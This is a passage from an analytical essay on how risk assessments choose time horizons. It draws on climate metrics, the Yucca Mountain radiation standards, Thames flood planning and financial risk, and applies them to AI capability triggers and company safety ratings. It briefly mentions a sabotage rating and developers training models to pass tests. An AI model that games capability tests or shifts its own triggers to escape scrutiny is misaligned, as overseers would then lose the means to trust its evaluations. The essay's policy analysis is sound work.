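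The same formula can convert a short consequence window into an equivalent discount rate. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts about harm over five years. For a permanent loss that starts at once, a five-year window is equivalent to a discount rate of 20% a year, and a two-year window to 50%. Few officials would defend either rate for harm to the public if asked directly.

Discounting poses a particular problem for assessing AI risk. If an assessor thinks civilisation has a 2% chance of ending each year, an effect in year 50 has only a 36% chance of mattering to anyone ($0.98^{50}$), which is a sound reason to give it less weight. But if the 2% comes from AI, the more dangerous the assessor thinks AI is, the less weight its slower harms receive. The calculation is consistent, but a reader who sees only the low rating for slow harms could find it reassuring.

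### Deriving the horizon from a temperature goal

Abernethy and Jackson (2022), in *Global temperature goals should determine the time horizons for greenhouse gas emission metrics*, call the present choice of horizon arbitrary and propose calculating it from the goals governments agreed to in the 2015 Paris Agreement, which are to keep warming well below 2 °C and to try to limit it to 1.5 °C. They used the IPCC's collection of scenarios that meet these goals to work out which horizon fits each one.

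Abernethy and Jackson calculated a time horizon of 24 years for the 1.5 °C goal (90% prediction interval 7 to 41 years) and 58 years for the 2 °C goal (41 to 74 years). Counting from 2021, these horizons end in 2045 and 2079. With these horizons, a tonne of methane counts as about 75 tonnes of carbon dioxide under the 1.5 °C goal and 42 tonnes under the 2 °C goal.

The government's choice between the two projects depends on the temperature goal. The methane project is worth 75,000 tonnes under a 1.5 °C goal, which makes it the better option, but only 42,000 tonnes under a 2 °C goal, which makes it the worse one. The two projects are equal at a horizon of a little over 45 years, so the methane project is better throughout the interval for 1.5 °C. The interval for 2 °C includes some horizons that favour each project, so deriving the horizon doesn't always settle the choice.

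The method still requires a value judgement, since someone has to prefer one temperature to another. But governments negotiated the temperature goals in public, and voters can understand 1.5 °C more easily than a 24-year integration period. If the goal changes, people can see that the horizon should change with it.

A more serious objection is that a 24-year horizon ignores all warming after the goal date, including the warming that carbon dioxide released today will still cause in 2100. Governments that relied on this horizon alone could spend their money on cutting methane and keep warming below 1.5 °C in 2045, but warming could then pass that limit because too much carbon dioxide had built up. The horizon is better suited to limiting warming by a certain date than to keeping it limited afterwards.

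The derived horizon also gets shorter as 2045 approaches. In 2035 it will be ten years, and a tonne of methane will count for more CO2 than it did in 2021. A company with constant methane emissions would therefore report a higher total every year. If officials kept the horizon at 24 years, it would soon extend past 2045, the date that justified it. An AI company would face the same problem if it set its exposure window to end on the date it expected a particular capability to arrive.

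### Ten thousand years for nuclear waste

In 1987 the US Congress chose Yucca Mountain, in the Nevada desert, as the only site to investigate for burying the country's most radioactive waste. Up to 70,000 tonnes would be stored in metal containers in tunnels deep inside the mountain. Over thousands of years the containers would corrode, and water could then carry radioactive material down to the groundwater that people use for drinking and crops.

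The National Research Council gives a half-life of 30 years for the caesium-137 in the waste, so almost all of it would decay before the containers failed. But neptunium-237 has a half-life of 2.2 million years. The dose to people nearby would therefore stay close to zero for a very long time and then rise, which makes the result unusually sensitive to the horizon.

In 2001 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set a limit of 15 millirem a year for the first 10,000 years. (A millirem is a unit of radiation dose, and an average American receives about 300 a year from natural sources.) The limit covered the dose to a hypothetical resident about 18 kilometres south of the site, whose habits would lead to a high dose. The Department of Energy, which was to build the repository, also had to calculate and publish the highest dose after 10,000 years, but no limit applied to that figure.

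EPA gave five reasons for the period, which the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia listed in its 2004 judgment, *Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency*:

- EPA used 10,000 years for other long-lived hazardous materials
- its general standard for the same types of waste used 10,000 years
- many other countries' programmes used 10,000 years
- no national or international radiation programme had ever regulated a longer period up to the peak dose, and a shorter period put more emphasis on features that engineers can control
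- projections of human exposure over very long periods were highly uncertain.

The first three reasons are that other rules use the same number. Peterson, Kastenberg and Corradini likewise point out that EPA had already used it for a repository in New Mexico. Consistency has some value, but it doesn't help establish when people near Yucca Mountain would be most at risk. The engineering argument is better, because a strict test of the first 10,000 years gives designers a reason to build good containers, whereas the geology matters more later on and they can't improve it.

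### A horizon that ended before the peak

At Congress's request, a National Academy of Sciences committee gave its advice in the National Research Council's *Technical Bases for Yucca Mountain Standards* (1995), six years before EPA's rule. The committee considered three possible reasons to stop counting harm after some date: society might decide that it needn't protect people after that date, the calculations might become too uncertain, or no significant harm might remain. It left the first to policymakers.

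The National Academy of Sciences found that neither of the two technical reasons supported a 10,000-year limit. The site's geology should remain stable enough to analyse for about a million years, and the greatest risk might come tens or hundreds of thousands of years after burial. If it came after 300,000 years, the EPA limit would cover only the first 3% of that time. The committee recommended assessing the repository for the time of greatest risk, as long as the geology would still be stable then.

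It also quoted an earlier National Research Council study's criticism that the 10,000-year limit "makes compliance rather easy". A repository could pass simply because its containers lasted slightly longer than 10,000 years.

The D.C. Circuit struck down the 10,000-year period in July 2004. The ruling was narrow because it depended on a law that required EPA's standards to be "based upon and consistent with" the Academy's findings. The judges didn't decide whether 10,000 years would have been unreasonable without that law, or whether 15 millirem was safe. They added that the case might have been very different if EPA had started from the peak and then adjusted the period for policy reasons. On this reading, EPA's mistake was to start from a customary number and treat the evidence about the peak as secondary.

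EPA had required the Department of Energy to publish the later peak dose, and EPA's lawyers argued that this made the rule consistent with the Academy's advice. The court disagreed because the peak dose couldn't affect whether the repository got a licence. Similarly, Anthropic stated in its February report that research might become automatable within a few years, but the report's rating covered only the current models.

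### Two limits for two periods

EPA had to set a new standard. It proposed one in 2005 and finalized it in *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008).

| Version | First 10,000 years | From 10,000 to 1 million years |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 rule | 15 millirem a year | No limit; publish the peak dose |
| 2005 proposal | 15 millirem a year | 350 millirem a year |
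| 2008 rule | 15 millirem a year | 100 millirem a year |

The proposed 350 millirem was the estimated difference in natural radiation between the valley near the site and the state of Colorado. EPA reasoned that people in the far future would be no worse off than many Americans are today. Most commenters objected to the figure. They also gave EPA new information, including that about 90% of the valley's residents lived in mobile homes, which affects how much natural radon they breathe. EPA dropped the comparison and chose 100 millirem, the internationally accepted limit on a person's total dose from artificial sources other than medicine.

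Critics replied that regulators normally allow a waste site only part of that total, often 10 to 30 millirem, to leave room for other sources of radiation. EPA answered that the area had no other significant sources and that it didn't want to speculate about future ones. By the Academy's figures, 15 millirem a year gives a person roughly a 7.5-in-a-million chance of a fatal cancer for each year of exposure, and 100 millirem gives roughly 50 in a million.

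EPA set two limits mainly because projections become much less certain with time. To measure this, its staff built a simplified model of a repository that only just met the 15-millirem limit after 10,000 years, then ran it until the projected dose peaked. The range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the dose widened about a hundredfold. The model assumed that no more containers failed during that time, so the full uncertainty would probably have grown more.

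This is good evidence that a dose figure for year 500,000 doesn't mean the same thing as one for year 5,000. It is weaker evidence that the later limit should be higher, because a large dose does people the same harm whether or not anyone could predict it. Some countries, such as France, keep the same figure but change how they use it. France applies it as a firm limit for 10,000 years and as a reference value after that. EPA believed it had to set a limit that a repository could pass or fail, which ruled out the French approach.

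Extending the period also changed which dangers the Department of Energy had to include. The rules allow it to leave out events with less than a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening in 10,000 years, or 1 in 100 million per year. Over a million years, an event at that threshold has about a 1% chance. EPA also wanted to let the department omit processes that made no significant difference in the first 10,000 years, but it saw that this would exclude ordinary corrosion of the containers. It therefore required the department to include corrosion, which does little at first but is certain to continue and eventually causes the containers to fail. A one-year test for deciding which AI harms to examine more closely could likewise exclude risks that accumulate, such as pupils' dependence on AI.

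EPA acknowledged that the end point of one million years is partly a policy choice. The Academy had said only "on the order of one million years", which some commenters thought could mean up to ten million. EPA wanted an exact figure because the timing of the peak depends heavily on when the containers fail. Without a fixed end, the applicant and its opponents could have argued indefinitely over whether the peak fell inside the period. A fixed number is useful when the people being assessed could otherwise influence where the assessment stops.

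The 2008 rule gives people in the distant future much more weight than climate accounting does. At the 3.3% discount rate implied by the 100-year horizon, a death a thousand years from now would count for less than a hundred-trillionth of a death today, so there would be little reason to regulate the waste for 10,000 years. The rule raises the dose limit from 15 to 100 millirem after 10,000 years, which is equivalent to a discount rate of about 0.02% a year. Officials in both fields were deciding how much future people matter, but they did not have to compare their answers.

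### How far the comparison with AI holds

Climate scientists and nuclear engineers can calculate effects far into the future because their models rest on physics. Countries that reported under the Kyoto Protocol used a 100-year value of 21 for methane, and the current figure for fossil methane is 30, a noticeable change that took a quarter of a century. By contrast, Cotra's forecast of AI ability for the end of 2026 looked much too low within two months. The Academy could also check its view of Yucca Mountain against a geological record going back millions of years, but no comparable record exists for AI.

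This difference rules out copying either number. It also makes the Academy's advice to look at the time of greatest risk less useful for AI. Engineers can estimate when the dose near a repository will peak because the waste decays and the containers corrode at rates they can study. The risk from AI may peak when a particular kind of system arrives, keep rising, or fall as defences improve. In the invented example of an attack with a chatbot's help, changing only the assumed growth moved the ten-year probability from 1% to nearly 100%, whereas the uncertainty in EPA's model took hundreds of thousands of years to grow a hundredfold.

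An assessor can still check whether a harm is rising when the horizon ends, which takes much less knowledge than finding its peak. After five years, the pupils' dependence was more than halfway to the serious level and still growing, which was enough to show that five years was too short.

The Yucca Mountain assessment most resembles AI risk assessment in its treatment of people. The Academy thought that experts could extrapolate human activity with reasonable confidence for only decades or, at most, a few hundred years. EPA therefore had the Department of Energy vary the geology and climate but hold society, human biology and technology constant. The D.C. Circuit called one use of this assumption "odd", though nobody in the case had challenged it.

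Assuming that society won't change is tolerable for a nuclear-waste repository, because the waste decays at the same rate whatever people do above it. A company that rates only its present models similarly assumes that AI technology won't change, but that technology is the source of the danger.

AI also lacks an agreed quantitative target. Abernethy and Jackson could derive a horizon from 1.5 °C because nearly every government had accepted that goal and scientists can measure whether the world is meeting it. The nearest equivalents in AI are capability thresholds, which differ between companies.

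The procedures behind these rules are more useful for assessing AI risks than the numbers in them. EPA had to publish its horizon and its reasons, so Nevada and environmental groups could challenge the first version in court, and members of the public could persuade the agency to lower the second limit from 350 millirem to 100. Nobody can challenge a rating's time horizon in this way if it is unstated. But the process was slow. EPA issued its first standard for this kind of waste in 1985 and the two-part limit in 2008, and the Department of Energy moved to withdraw its licence application in 2010, before any waste had gone into the mountain. An AI company would have replaced its models many times in the 23 years between the two standards, so a horizon for AI has to be easier to revise, as adaptive flood-defence plans are.

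## Flood defence and planning under deep uncertainty

Engineers who build sea walls also have to choose an exposure window, which they call the design life. This is how long the structure has to work, often several decades. The sea rises during that time, and nobody knows exactly how fast, so flood planners have developed ways to act on a rating they already expect to revise.

### What a "100-year flood" does in fifty years

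A 100-year flood is a water level that the river or sea has a 1% chance of exceeding in any one year. The hundred years is the return period, the average time between such floods. The chance of at least one such flood in $n$ years is $1 - 0.99^n$, or 39.5% over 50 years, although the name can suggest a century without one.

That figure assumes that the yearly chance stays at 1%. Suppose it starts there and grows by 3% a year, so that it is 1.03% next year and a little over 4% in the fiftieth year. The chance of at least one flood in fifty years is then

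$$1 - \prod_{t=0}^{49}\left(1 - 0.01 \times 1.03^t\right) \approx 0.68.$$

| Period | 1% every year | Growing by 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 9.6% | 11% |
| 30 years | 26% | 38% |
| 50 years | 39.5% | 68% |
| 100 years | 63% | 99.8% |

Someone who looked only ten years ahead would hardly notice the growth. Someone buying a house with a thirty-year mortgage should.

For most of the twentieth century, engineers throughout the developed world designed and ran water systems on the assumption of stationarity, which *Stationarity is dead* (Milly, Betancourt and colleagues, 2008) describes as the idea that natural systems vary within fixed limits. This let engineers estimate future floods from a long record of past ones, but the assumption fails in a warming climate. According to Milly and colleagues, the world was spending more than half a trillion dollars a year on water infrastructure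 planned on this assumption. They thought planners knew about climate change but had been slow to change their methods. An AI company that estimates next year's incidents from last year's count makes the same assumption with less justification.

When the yearly chance of a flood changes over time, the return period no longer has a single meaning. In the example above, the average wait for a flood is about 39 years, while the expected number of floods reaches one after about 47 years. An engineer could reasonably call it a 39-year flood, a 47-year flood or, based only on this year's chance, a 100-year flood.

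Rootzén and Katz (2013), in *Design Life Level*, proposed a replacement that starts from the design life. The engineer picks the years the wall has to last and an acceptable chance of failure over all of them, such as 5%. The design life level is the height $z$ that the water has exactly that chance of exceeding at some point in those years. If $p_t(z)$ is the chance of exceeding it in year $t$, and the years are independent, the engineer solves

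$$1 - \prod_{t=T_1}^{T_2}\bigl(1 - p_t(z)\bigr) = 0.05.$$

In a stable climate, a wall with a 5% chance of being overtopped in fifty years has to hold back a flood with a yearly chance of about 1 in 975. If yearly chances grow by 3% a year, the wall has to hold back a flood that has only a 1-in-2,200 chance in the first year, because the chance of that flood will rise to about 1 in 520 by the last year. The resulting flood level is labelled with its probability and dates ("the 5% level for 2030 to 2079"), while most AI ratings don't include both.

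The engineer still has to know how fast the chance of flooding grows. If it grows by 1% a year, the wall in this example needs to withstand a flood that now has a yearly chance of about 1 in 1,300. At 5% a year, the figure is about 1 in 4,100. Rootzén and Katz single out the statistical uncertainty in estimating such rare flood levels as an important practical concern. More data would reduce that uncertainty only slowly, and wouldn't settle the part of the disagreement that isn't about data.

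### Looking for the futures in which a plan fails

*Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* (2016) defines a situation as deeply uncertain when the parties to a decision don't know or can't agree on how the system works, which outcomes matter most, or how likely the inputs are. The definition also covers decisions that people make over time in response to the system, since each one changes what comes next. No single design life level will satisfy everyone in these conditions.

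In 2003 Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, then at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, set out a method called robust decision making. Analysts normally settle on a forecast and then look for the plan that suits it best. Here they start with a plan and look for futures that would defeat it:

1. They write down the plan, the quantities nobody is sure of, and what would count as failure.
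2. They build a simple model that can calculate the outcome for any combination of those quantities.
3. They run it for hundreds or thousands of combinations, without saying how likely each one is.
4. They search the failures for conditions that the failures have in common.
5. They change the plan to cope with those conditions, or decide to live with them, and run the model again.

The model has to be fast because analysts run it a great many times. Walker, Haasnoot and Kwakkel (2013) describe a quick, simple model as a key tool across this whole family of methods.

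In an invented example, a town's sea wall has 60 cm to spare. The council plans to start raising it in 40 years, and the work takes ten. The sea may rise by 3, 6, 9, 12 or 15 mm a year, and the ground may sink by 0, 2 or 4 mm a year, which makes fifteen possible futures. In six of them, the sea rises more than 12 mm a year relative to the land, and the wall is too low before the work is finished. If the council starts ten years earlier, the plan fails only in the three futures where the relative rise is more than 15 mm a year.

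The useful result is the 12 mm threshold, because two councillors who disagree about climate models can each decide whether they would risk the town on the sea rising less than that. Failure in six of the fifteen futures doesn't mean a 40% chance of failure, because nobody has claimed that the futures are equally likely.

The method can only find failures that the model has been set up to simulate. If North Sea storms change their usual tracks and push more water against the wall, this model won't show it. The results also depend on the range tested. If the analysts had tested rises of up to 40 mm a year, both plans would have failed in many more futures, and the council would still have had to judge which of those to take seriously. That is close to the judgement about probabilities that the method was supposed to avoid, though I think a stated limit is easier to argue about than a whole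 distribution.

### From tipping points to triggers

Robust decision making shows the conditions under which a plan fails, but a council also needs to know what to do next and when to start. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) combines two earlier planning methods into one for this purpose.

Planners begin by finding each measure's adaptation tipping point, the conditions under which it stops meeting its objective. The town's wall reaches this point when the sea has risen 60 cm relative to the land. That threshold is the same however fast the sea rises, but reaching it would take 150 years at 4 mm a year, 50 at 12 mm and 32 at 19 mm. Haasnoot and colleagues call the date when a measure reaches its tipping point its "sell-by date" and express it as a range. They don't think the exact year matters, and give as an example of a good enough answer within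 50 years on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest.

Next, the planners draw a map, similar to a metro map, of what could follow each measure. Each measure is a line, with a terminal where it stops working and transfer stations where planners can switch to another. In Haasnoot and colleagues' example, the present policy starts to miss its targets after four years, and four measures could replace it. Measures A and D would work for the rest of the century in every scenario. Measure C would too, except in one scenario, where the planners would have to switch again. Measure B would last only about five years. A scorecard beside the map lists the costs and side effects of each route.

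A planner with a five-year horizon would see no difference between A and B, and would probably choose whichever was cheaper. B might be the right choice if the five years brought better information and switching afterwards cost little. The map shows the planner that choosing B means making a second decision later.

The last step is to decide what to watch. A signpost is a quantity that planners track, and a trigger is the value at which they start the next action. The trigger has to come well before the tipping point, because the new measure takes time to build and the planners don't check the signpost every day. If the tipping point is $X$, the fastest rise they want to guard against is $r$, the lead time is $L$ and the interval between checks is $R$, the trigger can be no higher than

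$$X - r\,(L + R).$$

The town's council should therefore start building at 37.5 cm if the rise is 15 mm a year, the work takes ten years and the council checks every five years. If the work actually takes twenty years, the council should have started at 22.5 cm, so an error in the lead time can do as much damage as an error in the forecast.

When a trigger is reached, planners may defend the existing plan, correct it, or take up a new opportunity. If the plan's basic assumptions have failed, they reassess the whole plan. The conditions Anthropic listed for re-examining its sabotage rating are triggers for reassessment, because they end confidence in the rating without specifying which safeguard should follow.

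Choosing a signpost is difficult because the objective usually concerns a rare disaster, such as a flood with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year, which happens too infrequently to reveal a trend. Average sea level changes slowly, but planners can detect a trend in it much sooner. They therefore often have to monitor something other than the harm they care about, and hope that the connection between the two holds.

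### London's plan to 2100

The Thames Barrier is a row of ten steel gates across the river near Woolwich that rise to keep storm tides out of London. Planning and building the barrier and its associated defences took 30 years after the North Sea flood of 1953, according to *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (2008). Its designers expected it to last until 2030. The Environment Agency, the government body that runs the barrier, later extended this to 2070, according to the engineering institution IET.

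The agency began work on a successor in 2002, in a project called Thames Estuary 2100. Its most extreme early scenario was a rise of 4.2 metres by 2100, which would have called for a permanent dam across the estuary. Improving the existing system would have been enough for rises of up to about 2.3 metres. Choosing either at once would have been a very expensive bet, so the planners tied measures to water levels instead. On one of their routes, the measures were:

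| Rise in sea level | Measure |
|---|---|
| 20–30 cm | Raise the smaller defences around the estuary |
| 60–70 cm | Turn the barrier's gates further than usual and restore old walls upstream |
| 80–90 cm | Improve the barrier itself and raise the defences downstream |

The routes didn't divide until the sea had risen by more than 50 cm, so the agency could begin without knowing which one it would end up on. It then used the lead time to work backwards from each level and find when someone would have to decide. A rise of 50 cm takes about 140 years at the 3.6 mm a year that tide gauges recorded between 1990 and 2018. It takes about 48 years at the average rate in the highest official British scenario, which has the sea rising 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100.

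Some thresholds are precise. London Climate Change Partnership's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) gives one for the first raising of the downstream walls, by 30 or 60 cm depending on the place. The threshold is crossed when the water level with a 0.1% yearly chance at Southend-on-Sea, at the estuary's mouth, exceeds 5.24 metres above the national reference height. But statisticians have to estimate that water level because a tide gauge can't measure it directly, and a better estimate can move the deadline even if sea levels change exactly as expected.

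At the first ten-year review, reported in *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the Environment Agency adopted a faster projection of sea-level rise, which on its own would have brought every deadline forward. The agency also had a new, lower baseline for extreme storm tides, which it thought might allow a later date for the first work downstream. But the new baseline for ordinary spring tides (the highest regular tides, which come about every two weeks) was higher, which suggested that the walls upstream might need work sooner.

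The Environment Agency published the revised plan in 2023. The dates below come from the 2021 review, from the agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* and from its current guidance, *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*.

| Step | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| First raising of downstream defences | 2040 | 2040 |
| Time needed to plan that work | 5 years | 10–15 years |
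| First raising of upstream defences | 2065 | 2050 |
| Second raising of upstream defences | 2100 | 2090 |
| Decision on the barrier's future | 2050 | 2040 |
| New or improved barrier in operation | 2070 | 2070 |

The heights stayed the same, and the Environment Agency says they will not change if the dates move again. This is probably the plan's best feature, because an engineer who designed a wall for the 2065 deadline could use the same drawings for 2050.

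The agency moved the decision about the barrier ten years earlier but kept the same date for having it ready, because it had concluded that planning and approval needed two or three times as many years as it had allowed. Its sea-level forecast had been much more accurate, with the rise measured by 2021 close to the projections in the original plan.

To keep the choice open, the agency needs rights to the land for all seven of its remaining options for the barrier. Four of these options have very similar costs and benefits. A new barrier would stand further downstream, in one of two stretches of river where land is in heavy demand. But waiting saves money even if nobody learns anything in the meantime. At a discount rate of 3%, delaying a £20 billion barrier by ten years saves about £5 billion in present value.

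### A warning that may have come too late

On 6 August 2026 the Environment Agency added a summary of its 15-year monitoring review to its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) pages. The same month, Greenwich Wire (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that senior agency officials had told ministers the Thames Barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, ten to twenty years ahead of the plan, because its gates were being used more often than expected and wearing faster. *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* (Rosanes) adds that a replacement could cost at least £20 billion and take up to 30 years to build.

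If a new barrier takes 30 years to deliver and London needs it by 2060, work has to start in 2030. For a 2050 deadline, work should have started in 2020, a year before the first ten-year review came out. If the decision is made in 2040, the new barrier will be ready in 2070, after London has relied on a worn-out one for one or two decades. This is the bad case, because 30 years is the upper end of the estimate and 2050 is the early end of the range, but a trigger is meant to guard against bad cases.

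One of the plan's ten indicators is how often the barrier closes. The Environment Agency wants to keep this below an average of 50 closures a year, because the gates need time for maintenance. In 2021 it reported no statistically significant increase. Only eight of the years since 1982 had seen more than five closures, and the counts varied with the weather and tides, with 24 in one year, 20 in another and 50 in 2013–14. That stormy winter reached the limit but did not breach it, because the limit applies to an average. It does add five closures a year to any ten-year average that includes it.

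Rosanes reports that the annual number of closures should reach the limit of 50 by 2035. A rise from no detectable trend to the limit in about fifteen years is plausible because of how tides cause closures. At present only unusual tides come high enough for the agency to shut the gates, but as the sea rises, ordinary spring tides, which are much more common, begin to reach that level too. The count therefore stays low for decades and then climbs steeply. By the time a statistician can confirm the increase, most of the lead time has gone, so only the forecast, not the signpost, was useful here.

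The published counts don't clearly show that use has gone up. The barrier was close to its 200th closure in early 2021, and Rosanes gives a total of "more than 221" for 2026. That is four or five closures a year, about the long-run average. Either Rosanes's total is out of date or the officials were relying on engineering evidence that the count doesn't reflect.

The walls and embankments were also showing signs of ageing. By the 2021 review, the share in their target condition had fallen from 98.6% to 97.5% in five years, just below the Environment Agency's goal of 98%, and the agency suspected that they were wearing out faster than planned. The agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* lists faster deterioration among the reasons why the estimated cost has risen by about half since 2012. The planners had been tracking wear all along, but water levels trigger each measure, and a barrier can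 wear out even if the sea rises exactly as forecast.

A trigger is also useful only if someone can act on it. The Environment Agency maintains only 12% of the estuary's fixed defences, or 39% by length, and private owners, councils and others are responsible for the rest. Higher walls upstream would let the barrier stay open on more tides, but Rosanes reports doubts inside the agency about whether so many landowners can do the work in time. The agency does control the barrier's gates, and it plans to change how it uses them in 2035. It says that closing them for river floods as well as storm tides would make the barrier too unreliable to last until 2070. One expert quoted in e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood* was "fairly confident" that the barrier could last until 2050 or 2060 if the agency changed how it used the gates, forecast tides more accurately and raised the walls in London. The agency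 still intends to reassess the options by 2030 and decide by 2040.

Whether this counts as a failure of adaptive planning depends on the alternative. A fixed plan from 2012 would still set the upstream deadline at 2065 and the decision at 2050, so the reviews have clearly helped, though perhaps not enough. Haasnoot and colleagues quote an older warning that short-term results can't prove a planning method works, and that even years of watching one plan can't unless a competing plan runs alongside it. Two plans can't run side by side on the Thames, so researchers test these methods largely on simulated rivers, including a model of the Dutch Rhine delta. These simulations don't include landowners or a Treasury. There is good evidence that adaptive plans can be revised, but much less that governments then carry out the expensive work on time.

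London also had advantages that other planners can't count on. The barrier started out with decades of spare protection. Raising existing walls was cheap and worthwhile in nearly every future, so the agency could do something useful while it learned. Most of the change came from sea level, which rises slowly.

### Adaptive plans for AI

Several recent papers apply these ideas to AI policy. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) starts from deep uncertainty and recommends that policymakers have the capacity to act early and scale up, adjust their rules quickly as conditions change, and set risk thresholds suited to complex systems. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) notes that there is no agreement on a single path for AI up to 2030, and recommends that public bodies treat different classes of risk differently and choose policies that hold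 up across several possible futures. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites the same literature, including RAND's work on robust decision making and a study that applied the method to British state support for nuclear power.

These principles are hard to disagree with, but a regulator applying them would still have to choose a quantity to watch, a level that matters and a measure to take, and find out how long that measure would take to put in place. The Thames planners had worked out all four before they wrote their plan.

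Robust decision making can be applied to AI with little change. A company might test its models every six months and need eight months to build a safeguard. Its plan can fail if a model goes from the first visible sign of a dangerous ability to the ability itself in less than 14 months. As with the town's 12 mm, people can debate this threshold without first agreeing on a forecast. Recent AI progress suggests that a model could easily develop that quickly.

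Pathways are harder to transfer because of the arithmetic of the trigger. The sea rises by a few millimetres a year, so a planner subtracts the expected rise from the tipping point. AI ability has been doubling, so the planner has to divide. With a doubling time $D$, the trigger can be no higher than

$$X \times 2^{-(L+R)/D}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a danger begins when models reach a task-completion time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, and that testers check the models every three months. The table gives the latest safe trigger under the older and recent doubling times.

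| Lead time of the measure | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 129 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 108 hours | 83 hours |
| 8 months | 54 hours | 26 hours |
| 2 years | 11 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 5 years | 19 minutes | 19 seconds |

The best models had already reached about twelve hours early in 2026. For a measure that takes two years, such as a new law with inspectors to enforce it, they had therefore passed the trigger in both columns before the end of that winter. Anyone who thinks the danger plausible has to start such a measure now or accept that it will be late. For a measure that takes five years, no test of ability could serve as a trigger, so the decision has to rest on a forecast, as London's does.

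A government could also act too late if it underestimated how fast models improve. Suppose it assumed a doubling time of seven months and started a measure that takes two years to put in place when models reached 11 hours. If the true doubling time were 129 days, models would reach 160 hours about 16 months later, and the measure would be ready eight to eleven months after that, depending on when the next test fell.

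Under the Thames plan, the agency secures land before it knows which barrier it will build, which takes years off the work that remains after the decision. A company could do the same for one of the faster measures by building an age check and leaving it switched off. If that leaves two months of work out of eight, the trigger in the last column rises from 26 hours to 71, and the company has much longer to find out whether it needs the check. Some of this early work will be wasted, like the rights to land that nobody builds on. Testing more often also helps, but only where the lead time is short. The three months between tests are most of the delay for a one-month measure, whereas five years between checks adds relatively little to the delay for a 30-year barrier.

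Signposts are less reliable for AI. The tide record that the agency uses for Southend goes back to 1911, whereas METR couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours from May to November 2026. A company whose trigger was 26 hours couldn't have dependably detected it during those months. The flood plan also doesn't affect sea level, whereas AI developers can train models to do well on a test, and they write many of their own triggers. Google DeepMind, for instance, has already dropped its fixed testing intervals. The Thames agency changed its dates but kept its trigger heights the same, which an outsider can check. If a company changes its trigger, it becomes very hard to tell whether the danger has receded or the company has just changed its mind.

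Some AI measures also reach their tipping point in a single day. If the agency raises a wall five years late, London faces a higher risk of flooding for those five years and is then protected again. But a safeguard that depends on controlling access to a model fails permanently once an equally capable open-weight model is released, so its trigger has to come before that release.

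## How an assessment can choose, state and justify its horizon

Companies that report on climate change have to be much more explicit about time than companies that rate AI. The main international rule is *IFRS S2 Climate-related Disclosures* (2023), from the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), which sets standards for what companies tell investors. For each climate risk it identifies, a company must state whether it expects the effects in the short, medium or long term, how it defines those terms, and how they relate to its planning periods. It must also test its strategy against climate scenarios and state the horizon of that analysis.

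The ISSB doesn't fix the number of years. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, explains that suitable lengths depend on factors such as an industry's business cycle and how far ahead its investors look. A forestry company and a fashion chain can mean very different periods by "long term", but a reader can find out what each means.

The European Union sets default lengths for time horizons. Under EFRAG's *ESRS 1* (2026), drafted by the group that advises the European Commission on company reporting, the short term is the period covered by the company's financial statements, normally a year. The medium term runs from then to five years, and the long term is everything after that. A company that expects effects beyond five years has to divide the long term further if this gives readers relevant information. It may also define the medium and long term differently if the defaults would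 produce irrelevant information, for example because its factories last for decades. According to XBRL's *Revised ESRS become law*, the revised European standards came into force on 10 November 2026 and apply to financial years from January 2027. The revision removed more than 60% of the mandatory disclosures but kept the three horizons.

The European rules are a better model for AI because they cover harm to people and the environment as well as to the company. The ISSB focuses on a company's own prospects, such as its cash flow and cost of borrowing. For example, pupils' dependence on a chatbot may never cost its maker anything, and could easily increase the maker's sales.

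There is little evidence on how well companies follow such rules, and what exists is discouraging. The FRC (2025), which oversees company reporting in Britain, reviewed the first mandatory climate disclosures by large private companies and companies on AIM, London's market for smaller firms, and found their quality inconsistent. In its summary of the review, the Chartered Governance Institute says that few companies linked climate risks to specific time horizons or estimated their size. The review covered only a selection of companies, in their first attempt and under British rules rather than the ISSB's, so it doesn't give a general compliance rate. But it suggests that an AI regulator who wants to know the horizon should ask for it on a separate line and check that companies fill it in.

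### Why banks use more than one horizon

Banks have measured risk over stated periods for decades without settling on one. Christoffersen, Diebold and Schuermann (1998) wrote in *Horizon Problems and Extreme Events in Financial Risk Management* that "there is no one 'magic' relevant horizon for risk management." The right horizon depends on what a firm owns and what industry it is in, on whether the person asking runs a trading desk or the whole firm's finances, and on whether the answer is for the firm or its regulator. *Extending the risk horizon*, a chapter on financial risk models, notes that regulators usually require capital for market losses over 10 days, while banks' internal assessments of their total capital needs mostly look at least a year ahead.

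A bank can't simply convert one of these figures into another. The usual shortcut starts from volatility, the standard deviation of an investment's returns. If daily returns are independent and equally variable, their variances add up, so the volatility over $h$ days is

$$\sigma_h = \sqrt{h}\,\sigma_1.$$

The square-root rule fails in real markets because they have calm and turbulent spells. In the model that Christoffersen and colleagues used as an example, 95% of any departure from the normal variance is expected to remain the next day. Suppose volatility today is twice its normal level. The turbulence will probably fade over the next few weeks, so volatility over the next 90 days should be about 29% above normal. The square-root rule gives a figure 100% above normal because it treats today's turbulence as lasting. On a very calm day the rule underestimates future volatility, so a bank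 can't defend it as cautious.

Christoffersen and colleagues also tested how far ahead volatility is predictable. In 24 years of data on an American share index, they found clear predictability up to about a week, mixed evidence at two to three weeks and none beyond that. For longer horizons, they advised banks to put less effort into forecasting volatility and more into estimating the chance of extreme losses directly. Something similar probably applies to AI. Recent test scores are a reasonable guide to the next few months' models, but a five-year rating needs a different method from extending the same trend line.

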